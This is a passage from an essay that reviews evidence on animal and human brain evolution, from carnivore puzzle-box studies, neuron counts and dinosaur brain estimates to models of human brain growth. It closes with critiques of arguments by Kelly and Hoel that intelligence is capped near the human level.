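| Cats | 52 | 29% | −0.09 |
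| Hyenas | 7 | 29% | −0.19 |
| Red panda | 4 | 25% | 0.19 |
| Civets and relatives | 4 | 25% | −0.15 |
| Dogs, wolves and foxes | 25 | 24% | 0.19 |
| Mongooses | 5 | 0% | −0.42 |

Species with larger brains for their body mass did better (p = 0.013), after the researchers allowed for relatedness and several aspects of behaviour. Absolute brain size was not a clear predictor on its own. Even relative brain size is a loose guide, since members of the dog family have brains about as large for their bodies as bears do but were only about a third as successful.

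The researchers did not compare apex predators with other species, and the results by family show no consistent advantage for apex predators. Bears, which have few enemies as adults, did best. But the cat family, which includes lions and tigers, did worse than the raccoon and weasel families, many of whose members have to avoid larger predators.

Group size made no detectable difference either. This counts against one version of the social brain hypothesis, the idea that large brains evolved to deal with the demands of group life. Scientific American's *What Hyenas Can Tell Us about the Origins of Intelligence* contrasts the solitary bears, which did best, with the highly social mongooses, which were among the worst. But that contrast is weak because it rests on only five mongooses from two species.

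Animals that opened the box more than once became faster at it, which suggests that they learned how it worked. But success may also depend on persistence and dexterity. Animals that worked longer at the box tended to do better, an effect that was clear when the analysis included only species with at least three animals tested. More dexterous animals also tended to do better, although the evidence was weaker (p = 0.08).

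### Hyenas, lions and solitary cats

Spotted hyenas are skilled hunters that live in groups of up to 130. Holekamp and Benson-Amram report that hyenas match monkeys on every social problem on which both have been tested. For example, hyenas recognise one another's calls and know which of their group mates are related. After a fight, a hyena is more likely to attack its opponent's relatives than other low-ranking animals.

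Spotted hyenas also have larger brains for their size than the other three living hyena species. Group life could explain this, but so could hunting. Spotted hyenas have to anticipate what an antelope will do, whereas striped and brown hyenas mostly eat carrion and the aardwolf eats termites. The other three species differ in how social they are, but not clearly in relative brain size.

Skull scans of 36 carnivore species give more support to the importance of food. Species that mainly eat vertebrates had the largest brains relative to body size, and insect specialists had the smallest. Hunting vertebrates may therefore favour a larger brain whether or not the hunter has predators of its own. A safe, slow life is evidently not necessary for a large relative brain size, since weasels have some of the largest among carnivores even though they are born in large litters, mature quickly and live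 short lives.

*Social carnivores outperform asocial carnivores on an innovative problem* (Borrego and Gaines, 2016) compared lions and spotted hyenas, which live in groups, with leopards and tigers, which live alone. The social species were more successful at opening a puzzle box. Adult lions and tigers both have no regular predators, so their position in the food chain cannot explain why lions did better than tigers.

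*Big Cat Coalitions* suggests that comparisons across many families can miss differences within one, which may be why the zoo study found no effect of group size. But a comparison of two social species with two solitary ones cannot isolate the effect of group life. Borrego acknowledged that habitat and diet could also matter, as Goldman reported in Scientific American. Goldman also describes an earlier experiment in which 10 of 11 lions remembered how to solve a puzzle five to seven months later. Some had solved it only after researchers paired them with another lion, so company may help a lion find a solution even if the lion is no better at solving problems alone.

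The social species in Borrego and Gaines's experiment also spent more time on the task, and persistent animals were more likely to succeed. Persistence might be part of problem-solving ability, but it could also reflect hunger or boredom. *In what sense are dogs special?* similarly notes that meerkats' success at physical problems may owe more to persistence than to cognitive ability.

Temperament also matters in problem-solving. For *Scaredy-cats don't succeed*, O'Connor and Vonk (2022) asked zookeepers to rate the behaviour of 52 cats from 13 species. Cats rated as fearful and aggressive, or as cautious, were less likely to solve a puzzle box.

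Holekamp and Benson-Amram's own results show how much the setting can matter. Only 9 of 62 wild spotted hyenas (15%) ever opened the box, compared with 14 of 19 in a captive colony (74%). They think the captive animals did better because they were more used to metal objects and had less else to do. This difference within one species is larger than most of the differences between families in the zoo study. *Innovative problem-solving in wild hyenas is reliable across time and contexts* (Johnson-Ulrich, Holekamp and Hambrick, 2020) found that individual hyenas perform fairly consistently, but consistent differences in boldness could explain that.

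### The bear with a cat's neurons

A predator that has to outwit large prey might need more neurons than the animals it hunts. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert et al., 2017) tested this by counting neurons in eight carnivore species with a method Herculano-Houzel helped develop.

| Species | Body mass | Mass of the cerebral cortex | Neurons in the cortex |
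|---|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 0.8 kg | 3 g | 39 million |
| Banded mongoose | 1.5 kg | 9 g | 116 million |
| Cat | 4.5 kg | 24 g | 250 million |
| Raccoon | 6.2 kg | 24 g | 438 million |
| Dog | 19.7 kg | 65 g | 528 million |
| Striped hyena | 40 kg | 67 g | 495 million |
| Lion | 180 kg | 140 g | 545 million |
| Brown bear | 350 kg | 222 g | 251 million |

The lion's cortex had about as many neurons as those of the large hoofed mammals that lions hunt. It also had no more neurons than a dog's, although it was twice as heavy. The brown bear had the largest cortex but only as many cortical neurons as a cat. A golden retriever had the most cortical neurons of any animal in the study.

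In the non-primate mammals whose neurons researchers had already counted, the mass of the cortex is proportional to its number of neurons raised to the power of about 1.59. The cat fits this rule. The bear's cortex is about 9.2 times as heavy as the cat's, so it should have about 9.2^(1/1.59) = 4 times as many neurons, or roughly a billion, but it had a quarter of that.

Jardim-Messeder and colleagues think the energy demands of a large predator's life limit the number of neurons in its cortex. Catching large prey takes fast chases, which use so much energy that a predator cannot easily make up for a shortage by hunting longer. African wild dogs, for example, already use more than five times as much energy per day as they would at rest. If hyenas stole a quarter of their prey, the dogs would have to hunt for over 12 hours a day instead of 3.5, which their bodies probably could not sustain.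 Lions save energy by being inactive for more than 90% of the day, and a cortex with fewer neurons would save some too.

The energy saving would be small, however. On Herculano-Houzel's figures for energy use per neuron, the roughly 750 million neurons missing from the bear's cortex would use about 20 kcal a day. A 350 kg mammal uses about 5,700 kcal a day at rest. Even if each neuron used five times as much energy, the saving would be less than 2% of that total. Natural selection can favour a saving this small, but only if the missing neurons would have been of very little use to the bear.

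The bear is also a poor example of a predator limited by hunting, because it eats grass, berries and bulbs as well as meat. Hibernation is another possible cause. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues doubt this explanation because hibernating bears lose hardly any bone or muscle. Testing it would still require brains from bears before and after hibernation and from young bears that had never hibernated.

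The study examined only one bear, one lion and one striped hyena, so a single unusual animal could have produced the most surprising result. The ferret also had fewer neurons than expected, so the shortage is not limited to large predators.

If the bear's neuron count is typical, it is hard to reconcile with the zoo experiment, in which the bear family did best. Either cortical neuron count is a poor guide to success with a puzzle box, or the box is a poor test of intelligence. The zoo study included no domestic cats, dogs or raccoons, so nobody can yet compare their neuron counts with box scores.

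### Killer whales and sharks

The killer whale is the best candidate for a highly intelligent apex predator. Its brain weighs more than 5 kg, about four times as much as a human brain. Young killer whales learn hunting traditions from older members of their group. Off Antarctica, some groups swim side by side to make waves that wash seals off floating ice. In Argentina, others slide onto beaches to seize young sea lions. In the North Pacific, one population eats fish and another hunts mammals in the same waters.

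A large brain may contain fewer neurons than its size suggests. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, found 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex of one minke whale. An earlier estimate for the species, made with a different method, was 12.8 billion. The new figure is similar to those for baboons and elephants and well below the human 16 billion. For the pilot whale, a close relative of the killer whale, earlier estimates exceed 37 billion, whereas the scaling rule for hoofed mammals predicts about 3 billion. The number for killer whales could be equally uncertain, and their hunting traditions are more direct evidence of what they can learn.

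Being at the top of the food chain is also unlikely to be the main reason for killer whales' large brains. The minke whale's brain weighs 2.7 kg, although minke whales filter small prey from the water and killer whales hunt them. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, whales' brains changed significantly only about 20 million years after their ancestors became fully aquatic. The most common explanation is that whales needed greater intelligence for an increasingly complex social life. Another is that larger brains evolved as the oceans cooled because they helped brain tissue keep working despite the loss of heat, which water draws from the body about 90 times as fast as air does. On either explanation, killer whales probably inherited much of their brain size from ancestors that were not at the top of the food chain.

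Sharks, a group more than 400 million years old, show how long large predators can do without large brains. A great white shark has few enemies apart from killer whales, yet its brain weighs only a few tens of grams. Sharks' long survival, like that of the horseshoe crabs Klotz mentions, does not show that a larger brain would bring an individual shark no advantage. A larger brain might be harder for a shark to support than for a killer whale. A killer whale has a warm body and suckles its young, which then spend years learning from their relatives. Most sharks are cold-blooded, and their young have to feed themselves from birth.

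Tet Zoo's *The Continuing Debate on Dinosaur Cognition* points out that some cartilaginous fishes (sharks and their relatives) have extremely large brains for their size. Rays among them filter plankton or eat shellfish, so in this group, too, a large brain does not depend on being a top predator.

### How intelligent was Tyrannosaurus?

Estimates of the intelligence of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, another apex predator, have differed widely. In 2023, Herculano-Houzel estimated that it had over 3 billion neurons in the telencephalon. Popular Science's *T. rex was probably about as intelligent as a crocodile* reports that this is more than a baboon has. She suggested that large predatory dinosaurs may have resembled monkeys and apes in intelligence.

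Only the space inside the skull survives, so researchers estimate how much of it the brain filled, convert brain mass into a number of neurons, and then infer intelligence from that number. Kai Caspar and colleagues disputed all three steps in 2024.

Gardner, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, examined the first two steps independently. The brain fills about 30% of the space in a tuatara (a lizard-like reptile from New Zealand), 31–42% in crocodiles and their relatives, and up to 100% in birds. Birds also have far more neurons than other reptiles with brains of the same mass. If N is the number of neurons in the telencephalon and E is brain mass in grams, the simplest equations that Gardner and colleagues fitted to living species are:

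reptiles other than birds: log10 N = 7.25 + 0.80 log10 E

birds: log10 N = 7.77 + 0.93 log10 E

A brain that filled 31% of a *Tyrannosaurus* skull cavity would have weighed about 110 g. The table shows how the estimate changes with the assumptions.

| Share of the cavity filled | Brain mass | Neurons, using the reptile equation | Neurons, using the bird equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 110 g | 0.8 billion | 4.7 billion |
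| 42% | 149 g | 1.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 100% | 355 g | 1.9 billion | 14 billion |

Estimates from the same *Tyrannosaurus* skull can therefore be lower than a baboon's neuron count or nearly as high as a human's. The choice between the bird and reptile equations matters more than the share of the braincase that the brain is assumed to have filled. *Tyrannosaurus* was neither a modern bird nor a modern reptile, and its brain was far larger than those of the birds used to derive the bird equation. Gardner and colleagues accounted for the dinosaur's place in the family tree, assuming that its brain filled 31% of the braincase and followed the reptile pattern. They estimated about 378 million neurons, with a 95% range from roughly 100 million to 1.3 billion. They agree with Caspar's team that exceptional intelligence is unlikely, but call any estimate very uncertain.

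Even an exact neuron count would not by itself show how intelligent an animal was. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) report in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* that body mass explains about 80% of the variation in the number of telencephalic neurons among mammals, and 60% among birds. An animal weighing several tonnes should therefore have many neurons whether or not it is especially intelligent.

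In *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like*, Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) criticised both sides for oversimplifying. They consider neuron counts the best available brain-based guide to cognition in living birds and mammals, but they too think nobody can reliably estimate the counts for dinosaurs. They also argue that warm-blooded animals need so much food that they evolved better ways of searching for it, including the ability to mentally simulate possible actions. If so, warm-blooded dinosaurs may have had abilities that living reptiles lack.

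Caspar and colleagues reply that fossils do not show brains growing when animals became warm-blooded. Predatory dinosaurs were probably warm-blooded by the Triassic period, yet some lineages kept small brains for about 150 million years. This is good evidence that being warm-blooded does not automatically lead to a large brain, but weaker evidence of what those small brains could do. Caspar and colleagues also withdrew their example of whales as animals with more cortical neurons than humans but no greater intelligence, which the new minke whale count undermines.

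Caspar's co-author Darren Naish writes on his blog, Tet Zoo, that tyrannosaurs were more likely "reptile smart" than "primate smart". Living reptiles do well on a range of cognitive tests, so he does not mean that tyrannosaurs were stupid. If this view is right, *Tyrannosaurus* was the top predator of its time without being as intelligent as a monkey.

### What safety from predators changes

An apex predator is more likely to live long enough to benefit from a brain that takes years to develop. But whether a larger brain raises its fitness depends on how hard its prey is to catch, how reliably it can feed itself and its young, and what it can learn from others. These conditions differ greatly between a killer whale and a shark. The success of the raccoon family suggests that an animal can also benefit from intelligence without being an apex predator.

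A better test would compare apex predators with close relatives that face more danger but have similar diets and social lives. Few such pairs exist, and lions, tigers and leopards are too closely related to count as independent cases. If safety had no effect, six independent pairs would all differ in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time. Five pairs would do so about 6% of the time, so the test would need at least six to meet the usual 5% threshold.

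## How human intelligence came to exceed that of other apes

About eight million years ago, the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees were still a single kind of ape. The human brain is now nearly three times as heavy as a gorilla's, and no other ape comes close to human intelligence. If a species' way of life sets its level of intelligence, something in the human line must have made a large brain easier to support or more useful, or both.

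### The size of the departure

The australopithecines, early members of the human line, had brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, according to *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025). The table shows what came later, using figures, mostly for females, from *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018). EQ is the ratio of actual to expected brain mass.

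| Species | Brain | Body | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo habilis* | 0.60 kg | 32 kg | 3.9 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 0.85 kg | 56 kg | 3.6 |
| *Homo erectus* | 0.98 kg | 55 kg | 4.2 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1.16 kg | 54 kg | 5.0 |
| Neanderthals | 1.44 kg | 66 kg | 5.3 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 1.31 kg | 51 kg | 5.9 |

Between *habilis* and *ergaster*, the brain grew by about 40% but the body by 75%, so relative brain size fell slightly. After that, bodies stayed about the same size while brains kept growing.

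Venditti and colleagues estimate that relative brain size changed 23 times as fast on the branch leading to humans as the background rate for mammals. Their method treats eight million years at this rate as equivalent to about 180 million years at the background rate. Because it models evolution as a random walk, the extra time produces only about five times as much change on average. The branch leading to Temminck's mouse, a small African rodent, had a similar rate, about 21 times the background. Humans differ from the mouse partly in where they started, because primate brains had already been growing for tens of millions of years.

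Brain size and behaviour did not change together. By about 600,000 years ago, *Homo heidelbergensis* had a brain not much smaller than ours. Yet Dornhaus dates the first truly human degree of innovation, with varied stone tools, jewellery and signs of ritual, to only about 50,000 years ago. Wood, skins and speech leave few traces, so the change may have been earlier and more gradual. But some of the difference between humans and other apes probably comes from what people learned from one another after their brains had reached their present size.

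### Food and total energy use

A richer diet is the simplest way to move beyond the old balance. The calculation that human ancestors needed cooked food to support their brains depends on weak estimates of how fast apes can eat, and archaeologists disagree about when regular cooking began. But cooking was not the only option. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence* (Arold, 2021) also lists meat, honey and nuts, grinding and fermenting food, ways of walking that use less energy, and hunting in groups.

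In 2016, Herman Pontzer and colleagues compared the total energy that humans and other great apes use in daily life. They found that humans used about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, and about 635 kcal more than gorillas, after adjustment for body size. A human brain needs only about 320 kcal a day more than a gorilla's, based on Herculano-Houzel's figures for energy use per neuron. The extra energy could therefore fuel the larger brain and leave some for having children more often, as humans do. This suggests that human ancestors supported their brains largely by taking in more energy, even if a smaller gut also freed some. Measurements of living apes cannot show whether the extra energy came before or after the larger brain.

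More energy explains how our ancestors could sustain a large brain, but not why a large brain was an advantage. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2017) treats energy as a requirement that a species has to meet once something else favours a larger brain. In its analysis of primates, danger from predators leads to larger groups, and larger groups favour the cognition needed to live in them. But *Why big brains?* found consistent links between primates' brain size and their ecology, particularly diet, and some evidence for a link with social life. Comparisons across primates cannot settle what happened in the human lineage, which is unusual.

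### Help with raising children

A human brain stops growing by about the age of ten, long before the body does. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, points out that growing the brain early seems to delay the growth of the body, which leaves children small, vulnerable and unproductive for years. A mother who had to feed such a child alone could hardly have another one soon, but she can if fathers, grandmothers and older siblings help.

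Comparisons across species give mixed support to this idea. Mammals whose young receive care from others as well as the mother tend to have larger brains. But several studies found smaller brains in birds and mammals that breed cooperatively. Naked mole rats, for example, are the most specialised cooperative breeders among mole rats and have the smallest brains for their size.

González-Forero and Gardner suggest that these results differ because the kinds of help differ. Care for the young provides energy for a growing brain and ends when the child grows up. Help between adults can make a large brain less necessary, because an animal can rely on what its partner knows. In their model, human-sized brains evolve only if children receive substantial care, from the mother or from others. The model therefore supports the need for care, but it does not show that anyone besides the mother had to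 provide it.

### Competition with other people

The biologist Richard Alexander proposed that once humans had largely overcome predators and food shortages, their main threat was other humans, and success depended mostly on outwitting them, usually in rival groups. Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward developed this idea in 2005. In this account, every gain in intelligence makes rivals harder to beat, which favours a further gain. The benefit of a larger brain therefore need not level off the way it does when the problem stays the same, such as getting food from a cactus flower.

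The proposal fits the fact that brains kept growing after humans had become skilled hunters. It also explains why only one lineage became so intelligent, since few species dominate their surroundings in this way. But if two rivals in an arms race both double their skill, neither gains any food from the other, and both have a larger brain to feed.

In González-Forero and Gardner's model, frequent competition between individuals produced either brains too large and bodies too small for modern humans, or no large brains at all. When rivals are clever enough, food becomes so hard to win that a female does better by breeding early instead of continuing to grow. Competition between groups could also set off arms races, but brain size then rose and fell in cycles or collapsed.

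This is a problem for the idea that competition alone produced the human brain, but it does not refute Alexander. The model's contestants are all females who compete only for energy. In Alexander's account, people also compete for mates, allies and rank, and winning could be worth more than the food it brings. McElreath notes that some of the model's predictions depend on details such as exactly how skill affects reproductive success.

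### Culture

People learn most of their skills from others, and each generation can add to what it inherits. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) uses mathematical models and simulations to explore how learning from others could drive the evolution of larger brains. A better memory helps an animal more when its companions are knowledgeable than when it has to discover everything itself. Larger brains then hold more knowledge, which leaves more for the next generation to learn.

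In the cost-benefit model, culture would change the shape of the benefit curve. An animal on its own soon runs out of useful things to discover, so the benefits of greater ability level off, but a child in a skilled group can go on learning for many years. Culture would therefore increase the effect of a better diet, because making ability easier to fuel raises its optimal level much more when the benefits keep growing. This could explain why many animals eat rich food without evolving anything like a human brain.

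Other species, including killer whales, also have some culture, so culture alone cannot explain why human intelligence exceeds that of other apes. Human culture differs in that it builds up over generations, but this may itself require a fairly large brain. If so, something else must have started the growth in brain size before culture could speed it up.

### The González-Forero models

González-Forero and Gardner tried to find out which pressures could produce a human-sized brain, not just a larger one. In their model, each female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses part of its share to learn and remember skills, which help her get more energy. She faces four kinds of challenge: finding food alone, finding it with a partner, competing with another individual, and competing with a partner against another pair.

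The researchers used measurements of each tissue's energy use and searched for the mix of challenges that produced the most human-like adult. The best mix, which produced a brain of 1.28 kg, was 60% solitary challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals.

In this scenario, only the solitary challenges made brains larger. The social ones made them smaller, mostly because partners could rely on each other's skills. These percentages therefore don't measure how much each kind of challenge contributed to brain growth. With solitary challenges alone, the model produces brains and bodies about as large as those of Neanderthals.

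In the model, human-sized brains also evolved only when learning continued to bring large benefits as skill increased. The researchers suggest that culture made this possible, but McElreath points out that they did not model culture. The result is compatible with culture having been decisive, but it does not explain why other animals that face hard ecological problems did not follow the same path. McElreath also sees no clear implications for how intelligence evolved in other species.

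*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) used the same basic model and found that larger brains evolved in the model as a by-product of selection for fertility late in life. The earlier study had calculated only where evolution would end. The new one calculated each step along the way, as brains grew from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg over the equivalent of roughly 3.4 million years.

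In the model, a female's fertility depends on how many mature ovarian follicles she has, the structures that release eggs. Her chance of surviving each year is fixed. The brain therefore changes according to this rule, added up over every age j:

change in brain size = m × (L₁S₁ + L₂S₂ + … )

Here m reflects the supply of mutations, S is how strongly selection favours more follicles at a given age, and L is the genetic association between brain size and the number of follicles at that age. If every L were zero, the brain would not evolve.

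Suppose there are only two ages, and genes for a larger brain reduce fertility at the early age (L = −1) but raise it at the later age (L = 3), because a skilled adult has more energy. Selection is weaker at the later age, say 0.5 instead of 1. The weighted sum is (1 × −1) + (0.5 × 3) = 0.5, which is positive, so larger brains evolve. The simulation showed this kind of pattern. In it, hard ecological challenges and a long period of useful learning created the link between larger brains and higher late fertility.

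This differs less from the ordinary cost-benefit account than the word "by-product" suggests. Brains in the model are useful because they bring in energy that later supports reproduction. They count as a by-product because González-Forero separates direct effects on fitness from indirect ones, and only follicles have a direct effect in the model. A cheetah's speed would also be a by-product if it helped only by providing food for reproduction. When he included the indirect effects, selection did at first favour larger brains at every age. The brain could have a direct effect in a model where intelligence also prevented deaths.

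The models' success in matching human adults is weak evidence for them, because the researchers chose the mix of challenges to fit adult sizes and adjusted several other values to fit human growth. Fossils are a better test, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report mixed results. The simulated path to *Homo sapiens* fits the fossils fairly well. But simulated *heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals reach their final brain size within about 1.1 million years of a *habilis*-like ancestor, far sooner than the fossils indicate, and the simulated brain of *habilis* swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before it settles. The model also has early humans getting most of their food cooperatively and later ones getting most of it alone, which seems to conflict with what researchers know about apes and hunter-gatherers. González-Forero concludes that he has shown why the human brain could have evolved,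 but not why it actually did.

### Why the brain stopped growing

In the model, the brain stops growing when no available mutation would raise lifetime fertility. At that point, more brain growth would reduce fertility at some ages as much as it raised it at others. This evolved optimum shifts when the mix of challenges changes. Neanderthal brains were about 10% heavier than the modern female average, which confirms that a human-like body can support a larger brain than ours.

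Childbirth is the most familiar explanation for the limit on human brain size. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and a wider pelvis might make walking harder. But this limits the newborn's brain much more than the adult's. Less than a third of the brain's growth takes place before birth, and Arold attributes the size of the human brain mainly to the fetal brain's fast growth continuing into infancy. Evolution could presumably have extended that growth further.

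The mother's energy may set a tighter limit on pregnancy. In 2012, Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued that birth comes when the fetus is about to need more energy than its mother can supply. By then she is using energy at about twice her resting rate, which is close to the most that people can sustain for months. Other people can help feed a child after birth, so this limit does not determine adult brain size either. But it does mean that any further brain growth would have to happen in childhood, and a longer childhood delays reproduction.

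A more complex brain may also go wrong more often. Arold gives the example of the gene linked to Huntington's disease, a fatal disorder in which brain cells die. More repeats of a short sequence in this gene seem to help build the early nervous system but make the disease more likely. This shows that a trade-off is possible. But natural selection against the disease is weak, because it usually begins in middle age, after most people have had their children. Nobody has shown that brains slightly larger than ours would fail often enough to outweigh the benefits of their size.

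Finally, culture may have reduced the need for each person to be clever. Someone who can ask a neighbour, or later consult a book, does not have to remember everything. The model's result on cooperation is consistent with this. Culture could have favoured larger brains while people had to remember cultural knowledge themselves, then weakened that pressure once they could divide up the knowledge.

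Shared knowledge might even have allowed human brains to shrink. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 skulls and reported a decrease in brain size beginning about 3,000 years ago. They suggested this explanation by analogy with ants, which have smaller brains in some species whose workers divide up tasks.

Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decrease. More than half of the skulls came from roughly the last century, while only about two dozen represented the whole world in the two thousand years after the supposed change. With so few skulls, a difference in which peoples or sexes were sampled could look like evolution. This is a strong objection to the date of 3,000 years ago and to any link with complex societies, but a weaker one to the older observation that many skulls from the last ice age were very large. González-Forero and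 Gómez-Robles accept that brains have shrunk, and place the decrease within the last 10,000 years. Their model produces a decrease of only about 20 g, about 180,000 years ago, so it does not explain the one they accept.

Even a real decrease in brain size would not show that people became less intelligent, because bodies also became smaller after the ice age and brain size only weakly predicts mental ability among people.

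### Rare, short-lived or limited?

Arold and Dornhaus ask why human-like intelligence evolved only once, and Klotz asks how long it will last. All three draw sceptical conclusions from the human case, but neither question is about how intelligent a being could become. A trait can be rare because few lineages ever start to evolve it, and it can disappear soon after reaching a very high level.

Arold thinks intelligence usually hinders its own further evolution. He is concerned with the kind that can build a technological society, and argues that its ingredients are not especially hard to evolve. The human brain is roughly an enlarged primate brain, and many animals use tools, live in complex groups or learn calls from one another. Flight and echolocation each evolved several times, and he reasons that human-like intelligence should have too if it were both reachable and generally useful.

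Arold proposes that the emotional and social complexity that comes with such intelligence does increasing harm. Capuchin monkeys are clever and very social, yet the main cause of death in one well-studied population is fighting with other capuchins. Clever animals can also deplete their own food supply. Long-tailed macaques on some islands in Thailand have become so good at opening shellfish with stone tools that the shellfish are running out. He speculates that human ancestors escaped these problems because their brains grew quickly while they were still very thinly spread, at about ten people per 100 square kilometres, so they seldom suffered from crowding and conflict.

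The strongest reply is that the combination of traits needed may be extremely rare even if each trait is common. If human-like intelligence needed five traits, and each occurred independently in one lineage in twenty, they would occur together in only one lineage in 3.2 million. Arold accepts that nobody can calculate the real odds. History may also matter, since in González-Forero's simulations the conditions that produced human-sized brains in one population made brains disappear in another whose ancestors had smaller bodies. Intelligence could therefore be rare without being harmful to the animals that have it.

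Dornhaus doubts that survival on the savannah favoured human intelligence, because many other large mammals live there without it, and because early humans did not become more numerous as their brains grew. Her preferred explanation is sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because it attracts mates. Such traits, like the peacock's tail, can become extreme in one species and be absent from its relatives. Sexual selection would account for both the speed and the uniqueness of human brain growth.

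But mate choice is not needed to produce a human-sized brain, at least in theory. In González-Forero's model, females reproduce without males, and their brains still reach human size. Women's brains are also about as large for their bodies as men's, whereas peahens lack the peacock's long tail. Sexual selection can act on both sexes when both are choosy, so these points weaken the case for it without ruling it out.

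Dornhaus cautions that the existence of humans is very weak evidence of how likely human-like intelligence is to evolve. It evolved in about one in ten million cases if each species on Earth counts as a separate chance, but in one case out of one if Earth as a whole counts as a single chance. In addition, anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where such intelligence evolved, however rare those planets are.

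Klotz cites a study in which mammals with larger brains were at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. In past mass extinctions, the survivors tended to be small, unspecialised animals, and biologists have not found that intelligence helped. He also argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it, since humans can now destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

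That last claim is too strong, because evolutionary suicide requires no intelligence. Klotz's comparison with horseshoe crabs is also uneven, because it sets the age of a whole group of species against the 300,000 years that our one species has existed. Mammal species typically last one to ten million years, so ours is still young. The mass extinctions cannot show whether human-like intelligence helps a species survive, because no species had it at the time.

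The objection Klotz finds most compelling is that only an intelligent species could deliberately prevent its own extinction, for example by deflecting an asteroid. He answers that this remains unproven, and that humans have so far created new dangers faster than ways of controlling them. He may be right, but that depends on what people do with their knowledge. Klotz accepts that culture, which changes much faster than genes, might let a species learn to manage the risks it creates.

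## Whether an evolved optimum implies a ceiling

Brains in the human line roughly tripled in size after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, so the level of intelligence that suited earlier apes was not a ceiling. Anyone who argues for a limit near the human level therefore needs to explain why the human optimum would be different. Kevin Kelly, Erik Hoel and François Chollet all start from the fact that animals' minds fit their ways of life. Kelly adds that intelligence has no single scale and that nothing physical is infinite. Hoel adds that a mind that gets better at one problem gets worse at others, and Chollet adds that a brain can do little without the right body and surroundings.

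### Kelly: no ladder, and perhaps nothing above us

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the WIRED version of his essay, Kelly (2017) considers how to rank eight very different animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale. No scientific evidence supports any such ranking. He writes that a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is dim in other ways. He concludes that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also reject a single scale. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and below human level in others, and to make errors that few people would make.

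Animal tests give Kelly some support, since an animal's scores on different tasks are only weakly related. But comparing minds doesn't require a single scale. If one mind does better than another at every task on a list, it is better at that list however the tasks are weighted. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, adds that the label "intelligence" hardly matters, because some sets of skills are more effective than others for changing the world.

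Kelly himself expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions, although he thinks no single machine will do everything better. He compares this with the Industrial Revolution, which produced no machine that can beat an average person at every physical task. But different machines took over much of the heavy work, so the lack of one that was better at everything did not limit their effect very much.

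Kelly argues separately that humans may be at the top. Temperature, speed and space are all finite, he writes, so intelligence is presumably finite too, and "Why can't we be at the maximum?" But a finite limit can be far away. A cheetah runs at about 30 metres per second, and the speed limit, the speed of light, is about ten million times higher. Kelly's argument gives no reason to place the limit of intelligence at the human level rather than far above it.

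The two arguments also fit together badly. If intelligence has no single scale, it has no single maximum for humans to have reached. Kelly sees this difficulty and says instead that each ability has its own limit. But his own examples, squirrels for memory and calculators for arithmetic, show that humans are not at the maximum for either ability.

### Hoel: no best organism, so no best mind

Hoel's essay in The Intrinsic Perspective accepts that someone can define intelligence on one scale. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did so in 2007. They add up how well an agent does on every problem that a computer could generate, and give simpler problems more weight:

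intelligence = sum over all problems of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the agent's average success at a problem, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the problem. A problem that needs ten more bits counts for about a thousandth as much. Hoel objects that nothing could score extremely high, because most possible problems are like finding the two pixels of the same colour on a television screen, and people are very bad at those.

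He supports this with an analogy. An organism fitter than all others in every environment would have to tolerate heat better than bacteria at deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than any microbe and hunt better than a pack of killer whales. Likewise, he argues, no single brain can play perfect Go, spot the matching pixels, tell a funny story and factor enormous numbers. He says that improving a brain for one purpose makes it worse for others, so specialists will always outcompete a generalist. He cites research by Julian Togelius, who studies AI by having it play computer games, in which none of the simple programs did well across the whole range of games.

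The analogy is a good argument that no mind can be the best at everything. A ceiling near the human level is a much stronger claim, because it means no mind can be far better than people at most of what people do. Suppose a mind has a fixed number of points to divide among ten tasks. A generalist with 100 points puts 10 on each. A specialist with 100 points puts 55 on Go and 5 on each of the others, and wins at Go. But a mind with 1,000 points can put 100 on each task and beat both of them at everything. It still faces the trade-off, since a specialist with 1,000 points could beat it at Go. Hoel's principle is about how a mind divides its points, so it does not imply the limit on the total that a ceiling would require.

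Evolution has changed animals' total mental ability before. The Fribourg flies became better at learning about fruits and smells that had played no part in their selection, but their larvae survived less well. The large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer offspring. In both cases, the main trade-off for better learning was in these traits rather than in another mental skill.

*There are no free lunches* also points out that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, whereas Hoel's principle would lead one to expect the opposite. This is weaker evidence against the principle than it looks, because a trade-off between two mental abilities could exist in every person and still not show up when researchers compare people, if people differ more in their total ability than in how it is divided. Similarly, every household has to choose how to divide its money,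 but households with large houses also tend to have expensive cars because richer households can spend more on both. This explanation would still mean that total ability can vary from person to person.

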